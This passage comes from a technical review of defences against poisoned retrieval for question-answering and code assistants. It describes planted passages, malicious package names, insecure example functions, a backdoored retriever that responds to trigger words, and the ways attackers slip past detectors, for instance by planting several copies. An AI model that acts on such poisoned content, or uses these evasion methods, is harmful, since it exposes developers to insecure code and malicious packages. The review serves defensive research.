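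One test of an adapted version of TrustRAG used 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several passages, with one planted passage per question. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 responses both with and without the defence, because the defence removed it from 20 responses and 20 others gained it.

Searching for the attacker's words had hidden the defence's benefit. A manual check found that 16 of the 20 removals were real improvements, but only six of the 20 additions were real failures. In the other 14, the response mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. A language model judging whether each response endorsed the false answer counted 35 endorsements without the defence and 11 with it.

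Instructing the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence also looked like a better defence than it was. When Dahal and Xiong tried it, endorsements of the false answer rose from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions.

These counts depend on the judge, which often gave no definite verdict. When it gave one on endorsement, it agreed with human reviewers in 64 of 69 cases. It gave definite verdicts much less often on the quality of ordinary answers, and gave none on the correctness of 147 of 200 TrustRAG responses to clean HotpotQA questions. How much the defence harms normal use is therefore unknown.

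Ye and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their package experiments by counting import statements and ignoring comments. Insecure code is harder to identify, because a program can contain both a dangerous operation and the check that makes it safe.

Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that use only the retriever's relevance scores. One looks for an unusual gap between the scores of the retrieved passages. With a threshold set to flag 1% of clean searches, it caught 59 of 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA when the attacker planted one passage per question. When the attacker planted five, the detector caught none of 96, and its AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.46.

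The likely reason is that a single planted passage matches the question much better than its neighbours, which leaves a gap between its score and theirs. With five planted passages, every retrieved passage was poisoned and the gap disappeared. On Natural Questions, the same detector caught 32 of 64 cases with one planted passage, but only one of 92 with five.

TRACE and the clustering filters have the opposite problem, because they need several poisoned documents to detect an attack and miss a single one. A detection rate measured with one number of poisoned documents is weak evidence of the rate with another, and the attacker chooses how many to plant.

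The experiment is also relevant to Chen and colleagues' argument that poison too sparse for TRACE to detect should do less damage. On HotpotQA without a defence, the judge counted 35 endorsements with one planted passage per question and 77 with five, so sparse poison was weaker but still worked about a third of the time.

### How much of this applies to code

All three of these studies used question answering, so what follows for code is inference.

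Poisoned code and tutorials would usually not contain the user's exact request, since the attacker rarely knows its wording. Finding the request in a document would also be weaker evidence of poisoning than in an encyclopedia, because legitimate forum pages often have titles such as "How do I draw a line chart in matplotlib?"

Length would also be a poor way to detect poisoned code. An insecure function may differ from the secure version by a single missing check, while legitimate functions range from one line to hundreds. Length could help if the system cuts documents into equal segments, because a short planted page would stand out. In Kumar and Sahaym's legal collection, every clean passage had exactly 150 words. But an attacker can pad the page with ordinary documentation.

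Poisoned documents that recommend a package may still repeat its name, but honest tutorials also repeat the real library's name. A single insecure function has no such repetition to detect.

Some attacks on code assistants add text that a detector can look for, such as the odd strings in *ImportSnare* or comments that describe insecure code as secure. When Gadey and colleagues removed those comments, the attack on Code Llama remained almost as effective, but a detector trained to find them would have lost the signal it relied on.

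The attacker cannot remove the payload itself. A poisoned tutorial has to name the malicious package, and an insecure example has to leave out a necessary security check. A detector that relies on these features has a better chance of working outside its benchmark, but it also needs information that the document may not supply, such as whether the package is genuine.

Lin and colleagues' dataset would allow a fairer test, because it contains secure and vulnerable versions of the same functions. The two versions have nearly the same purpose and style, so a detector can't succeed by recognising unusual topics or wording. Researchers would still need to run a word counter on the pairs first, because security fixes often add lines and a detector could learn to flag whichever version is shorter.

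## Can poison be stopped before or during the search?

Lin and colleagues measured how well a language model distinguishes secure from vulnerable versions of the same functions, to check the judge that scored their experiments. They did not build a scanner for use at ingestion, but we can use their figures to estimate what scanning a whole code collection would find.

### Scanning the collection once

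The judge works in two steps. In the first, DeepSeek-V2.5 reads the patch that fixed a known vulnerability and the vulnerability's public description, and writes down the vulnerable pattern and the repair. In one example from 2022, the key line of the patch adds one condition to an *if* statement in C, and the model describes the fault as reading or changing a string past its end without a proper check. In the second step, the model receives a piece of code with patterns like this one and answers "found" or "not found" for each pattern.

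On C functions, the judge had a recall of 72% and a precision of 86%, where precision is the share of flags that are right. The test contained one secure function for every vulnerable one, so the false-positive rate f follows from

0.86 = 0.72 / (0.72 + f),

which gives f ≈ 0.117, or about 12%.

If we ran the judge on Gadey and colleagues' collection of 12,053 clean and 85 poisoned entries, it would flag about 61 of the poisoned entries and 1,400 of the clean ones. Only about 4% of the flagged entries would be poisoned.

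This calculation applies the false-positive rate for C to a collection that also contains C++, Java and Python. The judge's results for those languages imply rates of 16% to 19%. Using each language's own rate raises the number of false alarms to about 1,700.

The judge was also given the pattern of the vulnerability it was looking for, which a real scanner would not have. At ingestion, nobody knows which vulnerability a function might contain, so a scanner would have to check each function against many patterns, and every extra pattern adds another chance of a false alarm. However, the clean functions in this test were repaired versions of vulnerable ones, and most code is probably easier to recognize as clean.

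*Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (December 2025) provides a second measurement. Two human reviewers judged whether each of 100 Python programs, written by GPT-4o in one of the paper's attack experiments, was vulnerable. The paper compares their verdicts with those of a similar language-model judge and of Bandit, the rule-based checker. The published percentages imply that 52 programs were vulnerable and 48 were safe. The table applies all three sets of rates to the collection above.

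| Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate | Poisoned entries flagged, of 85 | Clean entries flagged, of 12,053 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, tested on C functions | 72% | 12% | 61 | 1,400 | 4% |
| Judge, tested on generated Python | 71% | 23% | 60 | 2,800 | 2% |
| Bandit, tested on generated Python | 21% | 6% | 18 | 750 | 2% |

The last two rows are rougher than the first because they come from 100 generated programs in one language. The judge flagged 48 of these programs, compared with a rate of 29.5% in the paper's main results for the same setting. This discrepancy is unexplained.

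A scan with so many false alarms could still be useful if the operator dropped everything it flagged. This would remove 61 of the 85 planted functions, along with about 12% of the clean examples. A large public collection could probably spare that many clean examples, but a company's own code base could not. If the remaining 24 planted functions are as effective as the ones removed, the share of tasks in which Code Llama reproduces the planted weakness would fall from 93% to about 47%, compared with 29% without any poison.

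That estimate assumes the attacker doesn't react to the defense. If the judge's misses are independent, an attacker who plants three versions of each function would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

Lin and colleagues suggest looking specifically for the weaknesses that models copy most readily, such as those that allow cross-site request forgery. Checking for fewer patterns should mean fewer false alarms. But vulnerability to cross-site request forgery is hard to judge from a code fragment, because web frameworks often supply the protection in a settings file elsewhere in the application.

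### Where a document came from

An operator can also judge a document by its source. The experiments on poisoned code don't measure how much this helps, so the argument for it depends on how the researchers planted the poison.

Provenance is a record of each fragment's repository, publisher, version and retrieval date, which the system stores with the fragment. It is most reliably useful after an attack, when somebody has found a poisoned document. The operator can then remove everything else from the same publisher and look up which requests received the poisoned document.

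The record can also be used to limit how many documents from one publisher enter a prompt. In Ye and colleagues' matplotlib test, poisoned documents took about seven of the ten retrieved places. With a limit of two per publisher, the attacker would need four accounts to fill the same places. This makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it, because accounts are easy to create. The limit also would not keep out a single insecure function.

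A stricter operator could index only approved sources, such as the official documentation of each library. An attacker would then have to compromise one of those sources instead of just publishing something. Choosing the sources is difficult, and popularity is an unreliable guide. A 2024 study by He and colleagues found about 4.5 million suspected fake stars on GitHub, where users star repositories they like. A short list also excludes many tutorials and small libraries, and the model often has the least information about these.

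Code from a reputable source can still be insecure. Lin and colleagues' vulnerable functions came from real open-source projects and were later fixed. A collection that indexed those projects before the fixes would contain the same functions, even with no attacker involved. The operator therefore has to record project versions and re-index a project when it publishes a security fix.

Removing duplicates at ingestion takes away the advantage an attacker gains by planting many copies of one tutorial, but it can also block security fixes. A vulnerable function and its repaired version may differ by one line, so a filter that removes near-copies will keep only one of them. If it keeps whichever arrived first, it rejects a planted copy of a function that the collection already holds, but it also rejects the official fix for a function that was vulnerable all along. A better rule would prefer the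 latest version from the original project, which again requires provenance.

### Averaging the fragments of a document

Other defences leave the collection alone and change how the retriever scores documents. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) proposes two. Both assume that the attacker starts with a document the search would not normally return and adds text to raise its rank.

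RAGPart cuts each document into fragments, say five, and computes an embedding for each. It averages the embeddings of every group of three, which gives ten versions of the document. The retriever searches each version of the collection separately and produces ten lists. The documents that appear on the most lists go to the model.

A small example shows why this works. Suppose each fragment of an honest tutorial has a similarity of 8 to the request. A planted page has four irrelevant fragments with a similarity of 2 and one fragment of added text with a similarity of 17. Of the ten possible groups of three fragments from the planted page, six contain the added text and average (17 + 2 + 2)/3 = 7. The other four average 2. The honest tutorial averages 8 in every group, so it ranks above the planted page on all ten lists.

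The protection weakens as poison takes up more of the document. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that a group becomes dangerous when at least two of its three fragments are poisoned. If two of the document's five fragments are poisoned, three of the ten groups are dangerous. If a third fragment is poisoned, seven groups are dangerous, so the majority vote no longer protects the search.

An attacker can defeat the method more simply with an insecure function that performs the requested task. All five of its fragments are relevant, so each might score 8, like those of the honest tutorial, and the two documents would have the same average.

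RAGPart adds little computation to each request. With the example figures from Pathmanathan and colleagues, preparing a million documents takes about 5 × 10^15 arithmetic operations, a sixth of the number needed to join the fragments' text in every combination and embed the results. Each search then compares the request with ten times as many embeddings as usual, which for a million documents takes about as much computation as embedding ten fragments.

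### Hiding words to see what drives the ranking

RAGMask examines only the documents that rank near the top. It hides a few tokens at a time and measures each document's similarity to the query again. If the similarity drops by more than a set amount, RAGMask discards those tokens. It then ranks the documents again by what is left, so a page that ranked highly only because of some added text falls down the list.

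With 20 candidates of 1,024 tokens each, hiding 32 tokens at a time requires 640 extra runs of the embedding model per request. That is still far less computation than generating a separate answer from every document with a large language model, but it could be slow without a graphics card.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested RAGPart and RAGMask on general and financial questions, with four retrievers and four kinds of added text. Both reduced the share of searches that returned a poisoned document. RAGPart reduced it slightly more, while RAGMask did less harm to ordinary searches. A perplexity filter could not have done the same, because some of the poison read more naturally than the clean documents. On Natural Questions, the average perplexity was 143 for clean documents and 74 for poisoned ones that a language model had rewritten to match the question.

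The poison in these tests began as randomly chosen documents unrelated to the question. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that their defences may fail if a harmful document is already relevant. For example, a passage that places Mount Everest in Spain resembles a correct passage about Everest's location, and a retriever cannot detect that it is false. They argue that a defence at the generation stage must handle such documents.

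Insecure example code is usually of this kind. Lin and colleagues planted real vulnerable functions with no text added to improve their rank, and one such function still displaced its clean competitors for 38% of requests. RAGMask would have nothing to discard except the words that describe the task, which the secure version also contains. The dangerous part is a missing check, so there is no dangerous line for any method to hide.

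### Do the important words belong in the text?

In *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025; not the RAGDefender team) also look for the tokens that raise a document's rank, then check whether those tokens fit the surrounding text.

1. For each retrieved document, GMTP calculates how strongly each token affects the similarity to the request, using the gradient of the similarity score. It keeps up to ten of the most influential tokens.
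2. It hides these tokens one at a time and asks BERT, a small language model, how probable the original token is in that position.
3. It averages the five lowest probabilities. If the average falls below a threshold, the system removes the document and retrieves another.

Kim and colleagues set the threshold at a tenth of the average score for 1,000 clean documents paired with relevant questions. In their tests on Natural Questions, relevant documents averaged about 30% and poisoned ones no more than 0.03%, so a threshold near 3% separated them easily.

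With one of the retrievers, GMTP removed at least 99.9% of the retrieved poison in three attacks on three sets of questions. One of these attacks used a language model to make the added text more fluent, and a perplexity filter removed 21% to 62% of its poison. On Natural Questions, GMTP cut the success rate of a PoisonedRAG attack from 80% to 3.5%.

The effect on ordinary searches varied. Kim and colleagues measured it with nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top. In the tests of the other two attacks, the score for clean searches fell from 0.418 to 0.389 on Natural Questions and by a third, from 0.171 to 0.114, on MS MARCO, a collection of web searches. The accuracy of the final answers fell by less.

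GMTP took about 20% less time than the perplexity filter and nearly 80% less than the defences that intervene during generation. But it needs access to the retriever's internal calculations, so a company that uses its embedding model through a provider's API could not run it.

None of these tests involved code, where rare words are normal. A function may rank highly because of an unusual class name or error code that BERT is unlikely to predict. Kim and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in prose, where GMTP removed relevant documents containing rare but important words when it averaged too few tokens. An operator would at least have to set the threshold again on clean code, and a model trained on code would probably work better than BERT.

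GMTP might detect the odd character strings that *ImportSnare* adds to raise a document's rank. It could also flag a name such as matplotlib_safe, since BERT would give that name a low probability in context, but it might flag a legitimate name such as psycopg2-binary for the same reason. It has no obvious way to detect a well-written function that lacks a check.

Kim and colleagues say they have not tested naturally written poison. They add, correctly, that an attacker who doesn't tune a document cannot be sure the search will return it, but an attacker doesn't need to be sure. Gadey and colleagues' attacker did not know the wording of the requests, and the search still returned the planted function every time.

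### Choosing at random among close matches

If poisoned documents succeed by ranking first, the system could skip the top result. Lin and colleagues propose using the second-best match or picking at random from several of the best. They left this for future work, but their existing results give a good idea of what would happen.

They measured what share of the retrieved code was vulnerable when the system took one example and when it took three. The share among the top three is also the chance that a random pick from those three would be vulnerable. Together, the two shares give the average for second and third place. The figures below are for the embedding retriever.

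| Attacker | First place | Random pick from the top three | Average of second and third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the request, plants five functions | 41% | 44% | 46% |
| Doesn't know it, plants about 7,200 functions | 27% | 35% | 39% |

In both cases, choosing at random would have delivered more poison than taking the best match, probably because the secure function for the task often ranks first, with vulnerable alternatives just behind it.

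Random choice does better against a lone planted function, which can take only one of the top three places. A random pick from those three would select it at most 33% of the time, compared with the 38% that Lin and colleagues measured for first place. Choosing from a pool of ten would lower that maximum to 10%.

But a random pick from the top five results is also less likely to return the best clean document. The embedding retriever ranked the matching function first 79% of the time and in the top five 91% of the time, so a random pick would return it only about 18% of the time. The other four results may still be useful, but the developer loses much of the benefit of searching.

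In another of Lin and colleagues' results, less similar examples seem safer. When the retrieved code was less than 20% similar to the request, 8% of it was vulnerable, as was 28% of the models' output. When the similarity was above 80%, those shares were 42% and 53%. But these figures combine both retrievers, and BM25 returned few relevant functions and little poison, so part of the trend may just reflect the difference between retrievers. The attacker also chose the planted functions for their similarity to the request.

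### A retriever with a hidden preference

All these methods assume that the retriever itself can be trusted. But many developers download theirs from a public site such as Hugging Face, where an attacker can publish one too. In the December 2025 paper on retriever backdoors, the model behaves normally until a request contains a certain common word, such as "file". It then ranks code that contains a particular identifier higher, whatever the request is about.

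The attacker also needs a few insecure functions with that identifier in the knowledge base. The researchers planted ten, less than 0.05% of the collection. When a request contained the chosen word, at least one planted function appeared in the top ten results in 51% to 66% of cases, depending on the word and whether the attacker knew the collection's contents. A single planted function reached the top ten for 19% of requests that contained "file".

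Ordinary tests would not reveal that the retriever was compromised, because on requests without the chosen word it ranked the right function slightly higher on average than the clean one did.

The attack's effect on the finished code is less certain than its effect on the search. GPT-4o's output was vulnerable in 29% to 41% of cases under the new attack, up from 18% without an attack. But an older attack still produced rates of 21% to 26%, even though it got poison into the top ten in no more than about 4% of cases. With so little poison retrieved, most of the older attack's apparent effect must have another cause, such as differences between the requests or errors by the judge. The new attack's rates were 5 to 21 percentage points higher than the older one's.

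The researchers first increased the number of samples in two older attacks until both worked about as well as the new one. They then ran three existing detectors on the planted code. The ranges below cover three chosen words.

| Detector | Recall, older attacks | Recall, new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 61–95% | 55–75% |
| Spectral method | 2–15% | 0% |
| KillBadCode, the token-sequence filter | 69–100% | 55–70% |

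KillBadCode appeared to catch more than half of the new poison, but the tokens it flagged did not include the attacker's identifiers. When the researchers ran it on a clean collection, it flagged exactly the same tokens. It had removed planted samples because they happened to contain harmless tokens that it flags even in clean code.

The paper gives no false-positive rates for any of the three detectors, so the results for activation clustering are hard to interpret too. For the word "get", that method caught more of the new poison than of the older kinds, although the paper says recall was lower for all three words.

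The researchers did not test the obvious precaution of checking results with a second retriever. An unrelated model should not share the first one's hidden bias, so an insecure function that ranked first only because of that bias would probably rank lower when the second model scored it. A re-ranker from a different publisher would provide this check, and some systems already have one. Developers can also use only retrievers from publishers they trust and confirm that the downloaded file matches the published one.

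### Pages and files that bypass the index

A scanner can inspect a live web page only when the page arrives, which leaves no time for a person to review the result. The system would also have to give the model the scanned copy, because a second download might return something different.

Newly cloned repositories cause a similar problem. When an agent copies a project to the developer's machine and searches it with *grep*, it uses no embeddings, so RAGPart, RAGMask and GMTP have no similarity scores to work with. The agent could first scan the whole repository with the judge described above, but a project of 12,000 functions would produce about 1,400 false alarms before any work began.

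A document can also change after it has passed inspection. If the index stores only an address and the system fetches the page again for each request, the earlier scan doesn't protect against later edits. Storing the scanned text and supplying only that copy solves this problem, but answers may then be out of date. An operator could go further and hold back every new document for a week, in the hope that someone reports any malicious ones in that time. The assistant could then retrieve nothing about a library's new release during its first week, when the model is least likely to have learned about it in training.

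## Can the model be made to tolerate a poisoned document?

Defenders can make a model less likely to copy insecure code from a poisoned document, but they can't yet make it immune. In one demanding test, security advice in the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 80–93% to 40–71%.

Defences of this kind assume that some poisoned documents will reach the model and aim to limit their influence. They are most needed against insecure functions that fit the request, because search filters cannot detect these.

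### Security advice in the prompt

*Give LLMs a Security Course* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence called CodeGuarder, which searches a separate collection of security lessons as well as the usual collection of example code. Most of the team had also worked on the earlier study of insecure examples.

DeepSeek-V3 generated the lessons from the official descriptions of past vulnerabilities and the code before and after each fix. For each vulnerability, it recorded what the code was for, why it was vulnerable and how the developers repaired it. Some vulnerabilities had several causes, so 12,053 pairs of functions yielded 15,087 lessons.

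Suppose a developer asks for a C function that allocates memory for a string and copies the string into it. CodeGuarder then works as follows.

1. A language model splits the request into sub-tasks, such as allocating the memory and copying the string.
2. For each sub-task, the system finds the two lessons about code with the most similar purpose. It matches on purpose because a request describes what the code should do, not what could go wrong.
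3. It scores each sub-task by how often language models make the mistakes in its lessons, and keeps the five highest-scoring sub-tasks.
4. It adds these sub-tasks and their lessons to the prompt, after the retrieved example code.

The scoring favours C. A lesson about null pointers counts 0.40 and one about buffer overflows about 0.26, but a lesson about any mistake not on the frequency list counts 0.01. SQL injection isn't on the list, so a database query with two SQL injection lessons scores 0.02. In a request with more than five sub-tasks, the advice on the query could be dropped. However, the scoring matters less than splitting the request into sub-tasks. With DeepSeek-V3 and a clean collection, 76% of outputs were secure with the full system, 74% without the scoring and 69% with neither step.

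The table shows the average share of secure outputs for four models on CyberSecEval, a benchmark of security-sensitive coding tasks.

| Example collection | Without CodeGuarder | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 61% | 73% |
| Poisoned by an attacker who knows the request | 51% | 67% |
| Poisoned by an attacker who doesn't | 60% | 73% |

The abstract reports a 31.53% improvement under the targeted attack, which is a relative figure equal to 16 percentage points. But CodeGuarder also raised the score by 12 points without any poisoning, so about three-quarters of the benefit is a general improvement in the code. The targeted attack's planted functions lowered the score by 10 points without CodeGuarder and still lowered it by almost 7 with it. The untargeted attack lowered the score by less than one point even without a defence, so it hardly tested resistance to poisoning.

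With the advice, code from all four models passed the tests as often as before, or slightly more often, on two sets of programming problems.

The security gain is less certain because the benchmark's checker looks for known insecure patterns. One lesson is to replace *strcpy*, a C function that copies a string with no limit on its length, with *strncpy*, which takes a limit. A rule that flags *strcpy* would pass the new code even if the model set the wrong limit.

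CodeGuarder also helped much more with some weaknesses than with others. With DeepSeek-V3, it prevented an average of 89% of one class of memory errors but only 8% of path traversals, in which a user-supplied file name gives access to files outside the intended folder.

### A harder test

Gadey and colleagues tested CodeGuarder against their own poisoned documents, with one insecure function per task. The table shows how many of the 85 attacks succeeded.

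| Model | Without CodeGuarder | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 (80%) | 34 (40%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 (80%) | 51 (60%) |
| Code Llama 13B | 79 (93%) | 60 (71%) |

CodeGuarder performed about as well against the new poison as its developers had reported in earlier tests. In the targeted test by Lin and colleagues, it reduced insecure outputs by 28% for Code Llama and 27% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Against the new poison, it reduced successful attacks by 24% and 25%, respectively. The new attack succeeded more often to begin with, so a similar proportional reduction left more insecure code.

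Code Llama produced the target weakness in 25 cases without any poison, so 60 is still far above its normal level. A second judge model, applying the same rules to the same Qwen outputs, found the weakness in 100% of them without the defence and 61% with it. This is almost the same drop, so the choice of judge does not explain the result.

Gadey and colleagues suggest that a model may acknowledge the security concern, or add a superficial check, and still let untrusted data reach the dangerous operation. The poisoned function has an advantage over the lesson because it completely solves the task, while the lesson describes a mistake in some other program.

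Advice seems to work better when a vulnerability has a standard remedy. Across the three models, successful SQL injection attacks fell from 23 of 30 to 12. The usual remedy, a query that keeps the user's data separate from the commands, is familiar to most programmers. Successful code injection attacks, in which a program executes text supplied by a user, fell only from 30 of 30 to 26.

The test may even have made CodeGuarder look more effective than it is. Gadey and colleagues made their poison by altering repaired functions from the same dataset that CodeGuarder's lessons come from. If they used the original lessons, some may have described the repair that the poison undid. Lin and colleagues had avoided this overlap by taking their poison from a different dataset.

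The defence also raised the average number of tokens per request from 1,238 to 2,236, and the average time from 5.2 to 9.2 seconds.

### Why advice may not stop a malicious package

A security lesson describes a coding mistake and how to fix it, but a program that imports matplotlib_safe may contain no such mistake. For the rainfall chart, CodeGuarder might fetch lessons about reading data files safely, but a collection built from past vulnerabilities can't cover a package that an attacker published last week.

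General advice to prefer secure options could help an attacker who puts "safe" in a package's name. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, some responses used the malicious library, with a comment justifying the choice as safer. Neither CodeGuarder study tested package recommendations, so the size of this risk is unknown.

It would be more useful for an operator to tell the model to import only packages that the project already uses and to ask before adding another. The model wouldn't need to recognise the poisoned document, as long as it followed the instruction.

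### Answering from each document separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, in which the model answers from each document separately and the system then combines the answers. A poisoned document can therefore corrupt only the answer drawn from it. RobustRAG counts agreement among the answers, while ReliabilityRAG, which also starts with separate answers, looks for contradictions.

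Suppose the question is which package to import for a line chart, and one of the ten retrieved documents is poisoned. The answers might be:

| Answer | From clean documents | From the poisoned document |
|---|---|---|
| matplotlib | 7 | 0 |
| seaborn | 1 | 0 |
| matplotlib_safe | 0 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0 |

In a simple vote, matplotlib wins whatever the poisoned document contains, because it leads by six votes among the clean documents and the attacker controls only one. In general, m poisoned documents cannot change the winner if the leading answer is more than m votes ahead among the remaining clean documents.

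The guarantee no longer holds when poisoned documents make up most of the search results. In Ye and colleagues' matplotlib test, about seven of the ten results were poisoned, so a vote would probably choose matplotlib_safe.

Free-text answers need another step, because "matplotlib" and "You should use matplotlib" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. In the settings for short answers, it keeps a keyword that occurs in at least

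min(0.2n, 3)

answers, where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". The model then answers again using only these keywords, without the documents.

In the example, n is 9 and the threshold is 1.8, so a keyword must occur in at least two answers. Only matplotlib does. The attacker could raise seaborn's count to two, but couldn't do the same for an invented name, because no clean document would mention it.

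The protection is weaker when few documents are relevant. If n is five or less, the threshold is at most 1, so a single mention is enough to meet it. With four useful tutorials, one poisoned tutorial and five irrelevant pages, matplotlib_safe would reach the final prompt alongside matplotlib.

Xiang and colleagues calculated how often they could guarantee a correct answer regardless of what a single poisoned document contained. With Mistral 7B and ten documents, they could do so for 71% of multiple-choice news questions, but for at most 38% of questions in the short-answer version of the same set.

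Real attacks did less harm than the worst case allows. Under an injected instruction, the undefended model answered 5% of the short-answer questions correctly, while the keyword version of RobustRAG answered 72% correctly.

### Why programs are hard to vote on

Two correct programs for the same request may share almost no lines, so a system can't simply count matching answers. RobustRAG passes the surviving keywords to the model in alphabetical order, which is enough to recover a name, but the model can't rebuild a function from such a list.

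Majority voting is also an unreliable way to choose secure code. If three of ten programs check a file path and seven do not, the vote favours leaving out the check, even if no document has been poisoned. Running the programs and comparing their results would remove the differences in wording, but it would not reveal the missing check on ordinary input, where programs with and without it behave alike.

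Voting can also discard the only document with the correct answer. Suppose a library renamed a function last month, and only one of the ten retrieved documents, the release notes, gives the new name. If the model answers "I don't know" from each of the other nine, n is 1 and the new name wins. But a code model can often write something plausible from memory, so it may use the old name nine times, and the new name then loses by nine votes to one. The operator could encourage the model to say "I don't know" more often, but this would help a lone poisoned document just as much as a lone correct one.

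Some tasks need several documents together, such as one on opening a connection and another on sending a query over it. RobustRAG can put neighbouring documents into groups, but this weakens the guarantee. Ten documents in groups of up to three make only four groups, so two poisoned documents in different groups would control half the votes.

Xiang and colleagues also designed a version for longer text that votes on each token. At every step, the model predicts the next token from each document separately, and the system adds up the probabilities. Since no probability exceeds 1, one poisoned document can add at most 1 to a token's total. If the leading token isn't far enough ahead, the system can use the token the model would choose without any documents.

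This version fits code better, because all the predictions continue the same partial program. Suppose the program so far reads "import matplotlib". If the prediction from each of nine clean documents gives the full stop in "matplotlib.pyplot" a probability of 0.9, the full stop's total is 8.1. The poisoned document can add at most 1 to the total for the underscore that would begin "_safe".

It would help less with a missing security check. If the clean documents are about other functions, they do little to support adding the check in the right place, so the result depends mostly on the model's default behavior, which is sometimes insecure. Falling back on a prediction without documents also discards information about new or private libraries, which is often the reason for retrieval.

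Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on questions and short biographies, not code. On a data-centre graphics card, it took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as an ordinary answer. The increase stayed below tenfold because each separate prompt contained only one document.

### Removing the document with the most influence

In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) keep the documents in one prompt and remove any that influence the answer too much. They reason that one poisoned document can override nine clean ones only if the model relies on it unusually heavily.

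Like D-SCAN, the Attention-Variance Filter measures how much attention the answer's tokens give to each document. It can count all of a document's tokens, or only the five or ten that receive the most attention so that long documents don't score highly just for their length. It converts the scores to percentages of the total and calculates their variance. If the variance is above 26.2, a threshold set on clean searches, the filter removes the highest-scoring document. It repeats this until the variance is low enough or it has removed as many documents as the operator expects to be poisoned.

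With ten documents, equal attention means 10% each and a variance of zero. If one document receives s% and the other nine share the rest equally, the variance is (s − 10)²/9. The filter therefore acts when a single document receives more than about 25% of the attention.

Several poisoned documents can escape detection when attention is split among them. If five poisoned documents receive 14% each and five clean ones receive 6% each, the poisoned documents receive 70% of the attention in total, but the variance is only 16. Choudhary and colleagues therefore limit their claims to searches in which poisoned documents are a minority.

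The table gives their results on short-answer news questions with one poisoned document in ten. The arrows show the change when they added the filter, in the version that counts all tokens.

| Model | Injected instruction succeeds | False passage succeeds | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27% → 2% | 23% → 9% | 72% → 64% |
| Llama 2 7B | 88% → 5% | 17% → 7% | 61% → 56% |
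| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% → 3% | 29% → 6% | 71% → 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 7B) | 50% → 10% | 17% → 9% | 56% → 57% |
| GPT-4o | 33% → 7% | 27% → 9% | 70% → 63% |

GPT-4o's attention weights are not public, so the researchers measured Mistral's attention instead. The filter still stopped most attacks, which suggests that a company using a closed model could try this approach. However, the filter lowered accuracy on clean searches by seven percentage points.

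The filter was also allowed to remove at most one document, which was the number of poisoned documents. A real operator would not know that number. For the false passages, the researchers repeated the poisoned text twice within each document to make the attack stronger, but this may also have made the document easier to find.

They then tested an attacker who knows about the filter and looks for wording that produces the false answer without concentrating attention on the poisoned document. The attack succeeded in up to 35% of cases, but with only 20 questions per dataset, the 95% confidence interval for that figure is roughly 18% to 57%. The attacker also needed up to 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) of computing per question, as well as access to the model's internals and the exact clean documents. The attackers in the code studies did not have this access.

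For code, a greater danger is that the filter removes the most useful document. Choudhary and colleagues assume that at least two clean documents support the correct answer, and they warn that the filter may remove a correct document when few others support the same answer. Gadey and colleagues passed only three documents to the model. At the same threshold, the filter would act when one of the three received more than about 41% of the attention. A clean function that exactly matched the request could easily exceed that if the other two documents were about something else. An operator would at least have to reset the threshold for code and for the number of documents retrieved.

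A malicious import may also be harder to notice than a false answer. The attacker's answer makes up most of a reply that is a few words long, but a package name may be only a handful of tokens in a 300-token program. Averaging over the whole program could therefore hide the poisoned document's influence on the import line.

### Do newer models resist better?

The results above show no steady improvement with newer models. The distilled DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025 and the newest model in the table, followed the injected instruction in 50% of cases without the filter, compared with 27% for Mistral 7B, from 2023, and 14% for Llama 3.1. False passages misled GPT-4o, by far the most capable of the five models, about as often as they misled the small ones.

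In the code experiments, the newest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, copied the planted weaknesses as often as DeepSeek-Coder-V2, but CodeGuarder's advice helped it more. With the advice, the number of copied weaknesses fell by half for Qwen and by a quarter for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. The difference was especially large for path traversal, where successful attacks fell from seven to two with Qwen but only from ten to nine with DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

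Qwen may therefore be better at using a warning without being more suspicious of a bad example. This could be due to its age, or to its being a general-purpose model, while the other two specialise in code. In the targeted test by Lin and colleagues, the general-purpose models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also gained more from the advice (17 and 19 percentage points) than Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (13 and 14). Lin and colleagues suggest that small models follow instructions less well, but Qwen responded best of the three models that Gadey and colleagues tested, even though it was the smallest.

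None of these is a current frontier model. Frontier models may follow security advice more reliably, but the same tendency to follow instructions could make them more likely to follow a planted tutorial.

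## Can the damage be caught in the finished code or at installation?

Checks on finished code or at installation are most useful against malicious packages. They are much less reliable against insecure code, and an injected instruction may cause harm before there is any finished code to check.

Checking late leaves less to check, because an assistant may read 50 documents but writes one program. The program for the rainfall chart might have three import lines, and a check on them works the same way whether the name matplotlib_safe came from an index, a live web page or a file the agent found with *grep*. The check can also look for a specific harm, and finding out whether a project already uses a package is much easier than deciding whether a tutorial is trustworthy.

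### Does the package exist, and since when?

The simplest check looks up each imported name in the public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. This doesn't stop a working attack, because once the attacker has uploaded matplotlib_safe, both the lookup and the installation succeed. If nobody has uploaded it, the installation would fail even without the check. The attacker can upload the package after planting the documents, so a name that was missing from the registry when first checked may later point to a malicious package.

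The lookup can still stop a developer from saving a program that imports an unregistered name, which an attacker could register later. Looking up the name in the install command is safer than looking up the name in the import line, because the two can differ. For example, Python code that imports sklearn needs a package called scikit-learn.

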